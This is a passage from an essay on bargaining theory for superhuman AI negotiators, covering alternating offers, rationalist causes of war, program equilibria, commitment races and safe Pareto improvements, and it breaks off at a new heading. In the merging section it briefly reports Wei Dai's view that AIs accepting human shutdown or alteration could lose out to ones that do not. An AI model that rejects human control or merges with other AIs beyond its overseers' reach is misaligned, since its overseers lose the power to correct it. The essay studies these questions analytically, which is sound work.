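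Going first gives Alice a small advantage, but it disappears if the players can exchange offers quickly, as computers can. With discount factors of 0.999 for both, the split is almost exactly equal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the players become more patient, provided they are equally patient. If one player is more patient, that advantage remains even when offers are fast. For example, if Alice's factor is 0.999 and Bob's is 0.998, so that he loses twice as much from each delay, her share is 0.67.

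The shares depend heavily on how waiting reduces the players' payoffs. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player loses a fixed amount per period instead of a fraction of the pie. In that version, a difference of one-thousandth of the pie in these losses can decide who gets almost all of it. Alice gets the whole pie if she loses 0.010 per period and Bob loses 0.011, but she gets only 0.010 if their losses are swapped.

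Other changes to the game also affect the predicted outcome. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each side chooses how tough to be, and tougher bargaining raises the risk of a breakdown. The side with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which leads to an exact 50–50 split. If a breakdown only postpones the deal, the equilibrium can include delay. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) keeps Rubinstein's alternating offers but lets the players' payoffs while they disagree depend on a separate game between them. This could represent a union and a firm that choose whether to strike or lock out workers during talks. The model can then have several equilibria, whereas Rubinstein's has only one.

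The claim that patience helps is more robust than any of these numbers. In both versions of Rubinstein's model, a player who starts to lose less by waiting never gets a smaller share and often gets a larger one. The reason depends on few of the model's details. Someone who can easily wait can turn down a poor offer, and the other side has to take this into account.

To use this prediction, we need to know which party is more patient, and intelligence doesn't determine that. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might be in a hurry, while one that expects to last for centuries might not mind waiting, unless a rival is gaining on it.

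### Why ideal negotiators might still fight

In Rubinstein's model, the parties agree immediately, but real disputes sometimes end in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tries to explain how this can happen between rational states. Because fighting destroys lives and resources, both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever outcome the war produced. War is therefore inefficient *ex post*, or in hindsight. Fearon asks what stops the states from agreeing on something better *ex ante*, when they have only what they know at the time.

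Suppose Alice has a 70% chance of winning a war against Bob. The winner takes the whole prize, which is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to Alice and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to Bob. Any deal that gives Alice between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize is therefore better for both than war. In general, if p is Alice's chance of winning and cA and cB are Alice's and Bob's losses from fighting, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more acceptable deals.

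The range exists as long as neither side likes to gamble with the prize, both agree that there is some true chance of winning (even if they don't know what it is), and they can divide the prize finely enough. According to Fearon, parties disputing an indivisible prize, such as a throne, can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, seem to have avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. A lottery would be less destructive than a war, but it only works if the loser accepts the result.

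Fearon sees two main reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both feel certain of winning, neither will accept less than $80, and no deal is possible. But fully rational states with the same information should agree about the odds, so their disagreement has to come from something one knows and the other doesn't.

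Private information can also cause a war when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose Alice can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. She knows that she has a 70% chance of winning a war, but not how much it would cost Bob. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it would cost him 0.2 and a 20% chance that it would cost him 0.1. If she demands 0.8 of the prize, he will accept in either case. If she demands 0.9, he will accept only if a war would cost him 0.2. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives her an 80% chance of getting 0.9 and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.6 to her, which averages 0.84. This is better for her than a certain 0.8, so she demands 0.9 and there is a 20% chance of war, even though neither side has made a mistake.

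If Bob tells Alice that a war would cost him only 0.1, she learns nothing, because he would want her to believe this whether or not it was true. Fearon proves a version of this result, in which an announcement that doesn't itself affect either side's payoffs leaves both the demand and the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German leaders gave this little weight. Their foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

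A costly signal, such as mobilising an army, is more believable because a bluffing state might not want to pay for it. But it can also make war more likely, since such signals often work by making it harder to back down. Fearon's argument assumes that the parties can't simply prove what they know. AIs might have better options if they could let each other inspect their workings, which is part of the appeal of binding programs.

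The other reason is that one side can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob will share a resource for ten years. A war now would give the winner all of it for the whole period, but each side would lose the equivalent of one year's use. Alice has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 years of use to her. Next year Bob will be stronger, and her chance will drop to 20%.

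Both would prefer a fixed deal that gave Alice 65% every year. She would get 6.5 and Bob would get 3.5, while he expects only 2 from a war now. But next year Bob could threaten to fight, which would then be worth 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 to him, so Alice could get at most 2.8 from the remaining nine years. Even if he gave her everything in the first year, she would get only 3.8 in total, so she attacks now. If Bob could bind himself to the 65% deal, the shift in power wouldn't lead to war. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to the inability to make a lasting promise, and not simply to the shift in power.

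In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon later pointed out a weakness in explanations of this kind. Long wars that scholars blame on mistrust often end in negotiated settlements, and if no promise could be trusted, it is hard to see why the parties eventually settled. He says the explanations do fit some wars well, such as the Second World War, when the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from 1943 largely because they didn't think a deal with Hitler would be enforceable.

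### Haggling over a secret price

Private information can destroy a surplus even when nobody can fight. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the simplest case, in which one person might sell an object to another and each knows only their own value for it. Suppose Bob owns a machine and Alice might buy it. To anyone else, each person's value for the machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They should trade whenever Alice values it more than Bob does.

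But Bob has a reason to overstate what the machine is worth to him, and Alice has a reason to understate what it is worth to her. One way to make them both honest would be to charge Alice whatever Bob says it is worth to him, and pay Bob whatever Alice says it is worth to her. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But if it is worth 40 to Bob and 60 to Alice, she pays 40, he receives 60, and somebody else has to put in the other 20.

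Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if both sides are free to walk away, no outsider adds money, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time there is something to gain. The proof covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including ones nobody has thought of.

The theorem doesn't mean that most of the surplus is lost. In the best possible procedure for this example, Alice and Bob each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if hers is at least as high as his. In one equilibrium, Bob asks for two-thirds of his value plus 25, and Alice offers two-thirds of hers plus 8.3, except when their values rule out a sale anyway. If the machine is worth 40 to Bob and 60 to Alice, he asks for 51.7 and she offers 48.3, so they miss a deal worth 20.

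In general, they trade only if Alice values the machine at least 25 more than Bob. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so they still secure about 84% of the surplus on average, the most any procedure can achieve. A fixed price of 50, which each side can take or leave, secures 75%. The ideal procedure is therefore only fairly slightly better than a fixed price, and the same sealed-bid game has other equilibria that do worse than the one above.

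More intelligence would not raise the 84%, because the theorem already assumes that Alice and Bob reason perfectly. To do better, they would need to change the situation, for instance by proving what the machine is worth to them. The result also depends on how they value money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. They think this is realistic for many human trades. We don't know whether it is realistic for AIs, whose attitudes to risk could be very different from ours.

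### Can rational players predict each other?

In the demand game, the only danger is that Alice and Bob misjudge each other's demands. Ideal reasoners might be able to predict each other's demands.

In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what follows if both players are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. They defined a strategy as *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where the belief gives weight only to strategies that pass the same test.

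The clashing demands from earlier, 70 for Alice and 50 for Bob, both pass. Alice might ask for 70 because she expects Bob to ask for 30, which he would do if he expected her to ask for 70. Bob might ask for 50 because he expects Alice to ask for 50.

If Bob never asks for more than he can use, the test rules out very little. Alice should never ask for less than 50, since Bob will always leave her that much. That leaves her every demand from 50 to 100 and him every demand from 0 to 50. Of the 2,601 possible pairs, 1,275 add up to more than 100 and so fail. Rationality doesn't rule those failures out, but the theory gives no probabilities for the pairs, so this doesn't mean that Alice and Bob will fail about half the time.

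*Nash equilibrium* also requires the players' expectations about each other to be correct. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, a forum essay, says that game theorists have found conditions, such as common knowledge of rationality and shared starting beliefs, under which highly rational players will reach an equilibrium. This summary is a bit too optimistic, because the result it cites, by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, also requires the players to know each other's expectations. Alice and Bob don't know each other's expectations.

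Ideal negotiators might learn to predict each other from experience. In a 1993 paper, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found that rational players who play the same game repeatedly, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

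For example, Bob might plan to ask for 50 in the first ten rounds and then drop to 40 if Alice hasn't given way. She may initially give this exact plan only a one-in-a-million chance. But each time he acts according to the plan, she considers it more likely relative to plans that would have had him act differently, and in time her forecasts become accurate. If Bob learns about Alice in the same way, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But that equilibrium might be much better for one of them, and they might waste a lot before they reach it.

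The grain of truth is hard to get because Bob's plan depends on what he believes about Alice, and hers depends on what she believes about him. John Nachbar has argued that in some games it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies people with those beliefs would actually use.

### Matching pennies

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that learning can fail completely. They use matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each show heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. If the stake is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Each can then easily predict the other's strategy, though not which side the other will show next.

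Now suppose the payoffs are slightly uncertain. Bob gains 1 when the coins differ and loses 1 when they match, except that he loses only 0.97 when both show heads. Alice doesn't know about the exception. If Bob expects her to show heads half the time, heads is worth 0.5 × (−0.97) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.015 to him, and tails is worth 0. The difference is tiny, but a perfectly rational player always takes the better option, so Bob always shows heads.

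If Alice forecasts this correctly, she will show heads as well. But then Bob's forecast that she was equally likely to show heads or tails was wrong. If he had forecast heads, he would have shown tails, and Alice's forecast would have been wrong. Both players can forecast accurately only if they randomise.

A rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. For Bob, that requires believing that Alice will show heads with probability 2/3.97, or about 50.4%. His forecast at any point depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, and if his payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that it equals this number exactly is zero. So in every round, at least one player is making a bad forecast.

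James Jordan had already made this version of the argument in 1993, for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future and might try to influence or test each other. In their analysis, a player has learned to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts goes to zero over time, which allows occasional mistakes. Even by this standard, for almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns and that play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium. Young (2008) explains in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling* that each player's learning complicates what the others have to learn.

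Foster and Young's theorem does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's. In both, the players are perfectly rational, see every past move and may care about the future. The results differ in these assumptions:

| | Kalai and Lehrer | Foster and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs | Must give some probability to the other player's actual strategy | Can be anything, as long as they don't depend on payoffs the player can't see |
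| How players learn | By updating probabilities | By any method that uses only observed actions |
| Payoffs | Each player knows their own | Each player knows their own, and nature draws them once from a small continuous range |
| Type of game | Any finite repeated game | Games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all moves |

Kalai and Lehrer's result differs from Foster and Young's because it assumes a grain of truth. If Foster and Young's games had one, the players would learn to predict each other. They don't, so the grain of truth must be missing for almost every draw of the payoffs.

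The main theorem in Foster and Young's paper is much narrower than the title, which suggests that rational agents are unpredictable in general. The theorem doesn't apply to the demand game, which has 51 equilibria that need no randomising. A corollary covers any finite game, with some chance of failure rather than certain failure. But it allows the uncertainty about payoffs to be arbitrarily large, so the original game can turn into something like matching pennies. The corollary therefore has little bearing on bargaining when the uncertainty is small.

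Still, parts of a negotiation resemble matching pennies. Bob wants to bluff when Alice will believe him and be honest when she won't, while Alice wants to believe him only when he is honest. Two ideal negotiators might never learn to predict each other's bluffs.

An outside observer could be better placed to make predictions than either player. Foster and Young note that the players' average behaviour may follow a regular pattern even when their individual forecasts keep failing. In one simple method of learning, each player assumes that the opponent will play each move as often as they have in the past, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, players who do this show heads and tails with the equilibrium frequencies in the long run. We might therefore be able to predict how often superhuman negotiators bluff, even if we can't tell whether one is bluffing at a given moment.

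### What holds and what varies

Some predictions hold in all of these models where they apply:

- Neither party knowingly accepts less than its fallback is worth.
- When a model picks out a single division, a party doesn't lose by having a better fallback or lower costs of waiting, though it may not gain either.
- If fighting is costly, the parties are not fond of gambling and they can divide the prize finely, some deal is better for both than a fight.

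Other predictions depend on the model:

- Alice's share of the original 100 units is 50 under Nash's rule and 66.7 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In Rubinstein's game, a very small difference in fixed costs can decide who gets almost everything.
- Ideal negotiators agree at once in Rubinstein's model, but they can delay in Rasmusen's and go to war in Fearon's.
- The loss from private information depends on the situation. In the example of the machine, it is at least 16% of the surplus on average.
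- Repeated play teaches rational players to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, and otherwise it may not.

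## Theoretical models of negotiators who can bind themselves

In Fearon's model, states go to war because they can't prove what they know or guarantee what they will do later. AIs might have ways around both problems. A human diplomat can't prove that she means to keep a promise, but one AI might let another read its code, or hand a decision over to a simple program that both sides can inspect. Theorists have shown how such negotiators could trust each other, but they have much less to say about who would get what.

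### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Whatever the other player does, defecting gets a player 1 more and leaves the other with 2 less. So if only Alice defects, she gets 3 and Bob gets 0. Since each does better by defecting, both defect and get 1, when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

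In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit computer programs, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Alice might submit this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate. Bob can't gain by submitting a different one, because Alice's would then defect and he would get at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

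But the programs cooperate only if they match exactly. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that Alice's program will defect against Bob's if he adds a comment to his code, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. Two AI developers who had never spoken would be very unlikely to write the same program character for character.

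*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at MIRI, uses mathematical logic to get around this. The best-known program of this type is FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and one might expect both to give up and defect. They don't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the steps:

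1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can see this from the code, so we can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever we can prove that about a statement, we can also prove the statement itself.
4. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

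FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other side will too, so nobody can exploit it, provided its logic proves only true statements. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average, when one simulated program cooperates outright and the others copy it.

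None of this requires an unusual theory of rationality. DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that an agent who cares only about the effects of its actions can submit such a program, because the other program will read it and respond. But the code must be readable, and today's AI systems are huge neural networks that may be too hard to read. One sceptic has compared their reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. AIs might avoid this problem by delegating to something simpler. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, suggests that they could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

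### Why readable code doesn't settle a bargain

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the only obstacle is that they can't trust each other. In the demand game, Alice and Bob want different agreements. DiGiovanni describes the first kind of problem as one posed by nature and the second as one posed by other agents. Better technology can be expected to help with problems posed by nature, but there is less reason to expect it to help with problems posed by other agents, because they will have it too.

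Tennenholtz's programs do little to narrow the range of possible outcomes. He proved, as *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises it, that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. In the demand game, Alice might submit "ask for 20 if Bob's program is the one I expect, and otherwise ask for 100", while Bob submits "ask for 50 if Alice's program is the one I expect, and otherwise ask for 100". They waste 30 units, yet neither can gain by switching programs. Letting Alice and Bob read each other's code therefore adds equilibria to the game, which already had too many to predict a single outcome.

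They might also fail to reach any equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

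Alice thinks Bob will probably submit a program that picks the second slot unless the other program always picks the first, in which case it picks the first too. So she submits her best reply, a program that always picks the first slot. Bob makes the mirror-image guess about her and submits a program that always picks the second, so they don't meet. Each program could have read the other perfectly, but neither contains an instruction that depends on what it reads.

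### Merging, thinking alike and shared norms

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai predicts that AIs will merge. This would remove the problem of trust, since a single agent has nobody to betray. He adds that merging could be an important competitive advantage. An AI that humans can shut down or alter might then lose out, because it would have trouble merging with one that doesn't accept such control.

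But Alice and Bob would still have to agree on the terms. Suppose the merged agent maximises

w × uA + (1 − w) × uB,

where uA and uB are the numbers of usable units that go to Alice's and Bob's purposes. If w is 0.51, the merged agent spends all 100 units on Alice's purposes. If w is 0.49, it spends 50 on Bob's, which is all he can use, and 50 on hers. They could avoid this jump by fixing the shares in advance or drawing lots, but someone would have to propose the shares or the odds. Merging is a very good way to carry out a bargain, and it doesn't tell us which bargain they will make.

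Critics have also objected that neural networks may not have explicit utility functions to merge. Dai answers that AIs could jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. That seems plausible but, like merging utility functions, it leaves the terms of the compromise open.

Another hope is that very capable minds will all think alike. If Alice knows that Bob decides by exactly the same procedure as her, she can treat her own choice as settling his. She would have no reason to adopt a greedy procedure, because he would be just as greedy. People call this reasoning *acausal*, because her choice is evidence about his but doesn't cause it.

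Yudkowsky says he developed his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly sane superintelligences who knew all about each other would have to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He suspected they would work something out, and he recommends the same doubt about claims that such minds would get stuck when bargaining. That doubt is reasonable, and it served him well in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players there already agreed on what a better outcome would be.

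Critch extends this style of reasoning to civilisations too far apart ever to communicate. He argues that they could work out some of each other's norms by asking which norms reflective beings in general would endorse. They wouldn't need to simulate each other, because an argument can, like the FairBot proof, refer to itself without looping forever. His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their home, or a civilisation's consent before visiting its planet.

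Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically. One reader pointed out that the more powerful a civilisation is, the less it may care about cooperating. Even if Critch is right about boundaries, a norm against crossing them doesn't determine where they are, which is usually what the parties to a dispute disagree about.

### Commitment races

The main argument on the other side starts from the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

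Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls this kind of contest a *commitment race*. He has in mind agents who choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they yield to threats they believe. Each therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. The order in which they learn things matters more than clock time. If Bob predicts Alice's commitment and adapts to it, she has in effect moved first, even if she hasn't made the commitment yet.

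An AI in a hurry might bind itself too early, before it has thought very hard. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to fight anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units. Alice thinks Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is fair, so she binds herself to accept no less than 66.7. Bob prefers Nash's rule and binds himself to accept no less than 50. Their demands add up to 116.7, so they can't agree, and both get nothing. They fail even though each applied a respectable rule correctly and neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

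Humans also make threats and mostly cope with them, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might do worse. An AI could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, others would find the commitment easier to believe, and a sufficiently powerful AI might have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

One objection is that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it. If Bob drives blindfolded, Alice gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replies that the blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because Bob is betting that Alice will see it and swerve. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes this move. While Alice builds a sophisticated program of her own, she might refuse to hear about Bob's commitments so that he gains nothing by rushing out a high demand, and Bob might be doing the same.

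### Three ways to avoid a clash

DiGiovanni, who wrote that model, asks a harder question. If Alice and Bob have no secrets and can make any conditional commitment they like, why wouldn't they always make compatible demands? In 2026, he considered three ways they might try to make their demands compatible.

The obvious option is for Bob to look at Alice's program before he commits. If she has registered it on a server they both trust, he can read it and then choose a demand that fits. But Alice can anticipate this. Someone who looks first is probably planning to adapt, so she has a reason to add a clause to her program: "If Bob looked before committing, demand more."

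As an example with invented numbers, suppose Bob expects Alice's program to leave him only 20 units if he looks. If he commits to 50 without looking, he thinks there is a 60% chance that her program will leave him that much and a 40% chance that they both get nothing. Committing without looking is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 units to him on average, so he doesn't look. If they end up with no deal, he will wish he had looked, but his choice wasn't a mistake given what he knew. Looking would have been better if he had thought the chance of success was below 40%.

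Bob could instead write a program that starts by asking for 50 and asks for less if that clashes with Alice's demand. This fails for much the same reason. Alice has an incentive to demand more from any program that backs down, and if Bob expects her to, he may prefer a program that doesn't back down.

Alice's clauses are also risky for her, because she could lose the whole deal if Bob has bound himself to refuse any program that penalises him for looking or for backing down. So DiGiovanni's argument shows that she might include them, but showing that she would requires a further claim about what she expects of Bob.

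The remaining possibility is that Alice and Bob share a decision procedure and so reach compatible demands without observing each other. DiGiovanni had already criticised this idea in 2023. Two AIs could accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. We also can't assume that both will converge on the most effective way of bargaining, because what works depends on the other party. An AI that has mostly met pushovers will learn different habits from one that has mostly met fanatics. And AIs may become powerful enough to fight over large stakes well before they have converged.

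In the same article, DiGiovanni considers *updateless* agents, which follow the commitments they would have wanted to make before learning what they now know. These agents don't need to rush into commitments, so they are less likely to make foolish ones. But if Alice and Bob both ignore what they have learned about each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken blind. Each will still be tempted to dare if it started out believing that the other would probably swerve.

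DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that aggressive demands won't be the norm, since fewer agents accept them. But he disputes the claim that intelligence guarantees agreement, and I think anyone who makes that claim has to explain which of his three routes works after all.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races trap only agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He illustrates a better response with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 they would have received by asking for an even split.

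If Bob thinks Alice's fair share is F and she demands D, he accepts with a probability just under F/D. Suppose Bob follows this policy and has not bound himself to insist on 50. If Alice demands 66.7 and he thinks 50 is fair, he accepts slightly under 75% of the time (50/66.7 = 0.75). Alice averages just under 50. Bob averages just under 25, which is more than the zero he would get by always refusing but less than the 33.3 he would get by always accepting. He gives up about 8 units on average so that nobody can gain by demanding more than he thinks is fair.

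The policy works best on opponents who know about it and adjust. DiGiovanni objects that Alice may have avoided learning Bob's policy, for the same reason that Bob avoids basing his on hers. In this example, she also sincerely believes that 66.7 is fair, so they lose slightly more than a quarter of their deals to an honest disagreement. If Bob makes the offer and asks for 50, Alice can apply the same policy to him. She thinks he deserves 33.3, so she accepts slightly under two-thirds of the time.

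A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests another way to limit the losses when demands conflict. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of its demand. This works well for small disagreements, since both sides get 47 if both demand 51. But they get only 20 each if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two-thirds.

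Even people who have worked on the problem for years don't know whether superintelligences would find something better. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he cannot derive one from first principles. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He thinks the outcome might be a messy mixture of racing and trading, with everyone being as clever as they can.

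Kokotajlo expects that truly rational agents will probably cope, and he worries more about the agents people will actually build. He also notes that bullying works only if the victims are likely to give in. Humans have inherited a stubborn resistance to exploitation, and if most AIs acquire something similar, a bully will mainly get into fights.

A reader of DiGiovanni's 2023 article asked why humans shouldn't leave this problem to the AIs. DiGiovanni replied that people might make bad commitments on an early AI's behalf before it can object, and that an AI that is good at other problems won't necessarily be good at this one.

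### Safe Pareto improvements

If Alice and Bob can't agree on a division, they may still be able to agree to make failure less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed this in 2022 under the name *safe Pareto improvement*, which is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties about to go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

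It is difficult to make the improvement safe, because a safe improvement has to be better for both players however they would have played the original game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether we should let two people play Chicken or just give them $5 each. We can't say without knowing how they would play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in Chicken. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's:

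| | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the replacement is half the original plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change anyone's preferences between gambles, so Alice has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If she was sure that Bob would swerve, she still is. But every outcome is at least as good for both players, and a clash does them far less harm.

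The extra value comes from an option that Bob would never choose by himself, which is to concede and leave Alice with 8 and himself with 0. Before playing, Alice and Bob bind themselves to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and then do whatever produces the payoffs in the right-hand column. If Alice writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", he concedes and she pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

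All of this assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this formally. The assumption is plausible for players who care only about payoffs, though a player might still take a piece of paper less seriously than a speeding car.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several versions of the method on random games, 50,000 for each size from 3 to 9 options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. But the demand game has no safe improvement of this kind, even with payments. No change to a 70–30 or a 60–40 split can benefit both sides, so the replacement would have to keep both splits unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged for each player leaves all the others unchanged too.

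In the most inventive version, Alice and Bob sell an outsider the right to collect whatever they would otherwise have wasted. If their demands clash, they still get nothing, but the buyer gets the 100 units. A buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a clash should be willing to pay up to 10 units' worth of money for that right, and Alice and Bob can share the price. The buyer must have no influence over how they play, and they mustn't learn the price until after they have made their demands, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was.

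DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that *renegotiate*. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to the original plans. The paper proves that Alice loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate if she is certain that Bob's program won't punish her for it.

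Choosing which improvement to propose is then a new bargaining problem. The paper solves part of it by letting each program accept a whole set of improvements. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each side gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. For Alice and Bob's 100 units, this guarantees her 50 and him nothing, since efficient divisions range from 50–50 to 100–0. So if their demands of 66.7 and 50 clashed, they would still save half the surplus, but all of it would go to Alice. The guarantee matters much more when a clash means war, because it leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. The paper also shows that, in general, no stronger guarantee is possible.

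The model assumes that players can read each other's programs exactly and submit their own at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a further problem, one that also occurs in insurance. If Alice knows that a clash will do little damage, she may demand more, so Bob should take part only if he can tell that doing so won't raise her demands.

The Center expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that AIs or their developers might rule these out by accident. For example, a developer might strictly forbid an AI to change its values, for good safety reasons. This would also forbid the AI to adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that rivals can threaten instead of what it originally cared about, so that a threat does less damage if carried out.

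### Disagreements about logic and about minds

No one in this debate disputes that two FairBots cooperate, or that demands for 66.7 and 50 add up to more than 100. The main open question of logic is whether some way of making decisions does well in commitment races against a wide range of opponents. Yudkowsky suspects that one exists and Dai is doubtful. Reasoning alone could show which of them is right.

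Most of the other disagreements are about which minds will exist and what they will believe about each other. DiGiovanni's Bob commits without looking first because he gives himself a 60% chance of success, and he would look first if he put it at 30%. No theorem determines which probability he should use. Whether minds will converge is also an empirical question. Two copies of the same model are fairly close to Tennenholtz's identical programs, and each has good reason to expect the other to reason as it does. But as Torges pointed out, systems from separate projects may not be similar.

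## Bargaining experiments with humans and apes

Nobody can work out from theory alone what real negotiators will expect of each other, but experimenters can watch them bargain. If cleverer negotiators reliably played closer to the theory, or reached better deals, we might extend that trend to minds more intelligent than ours. Researchers have run versions of the same few games with students, villagers, chimpanzees and bonobos, and the results give some idea of whether such a trend exists.

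### Human offers

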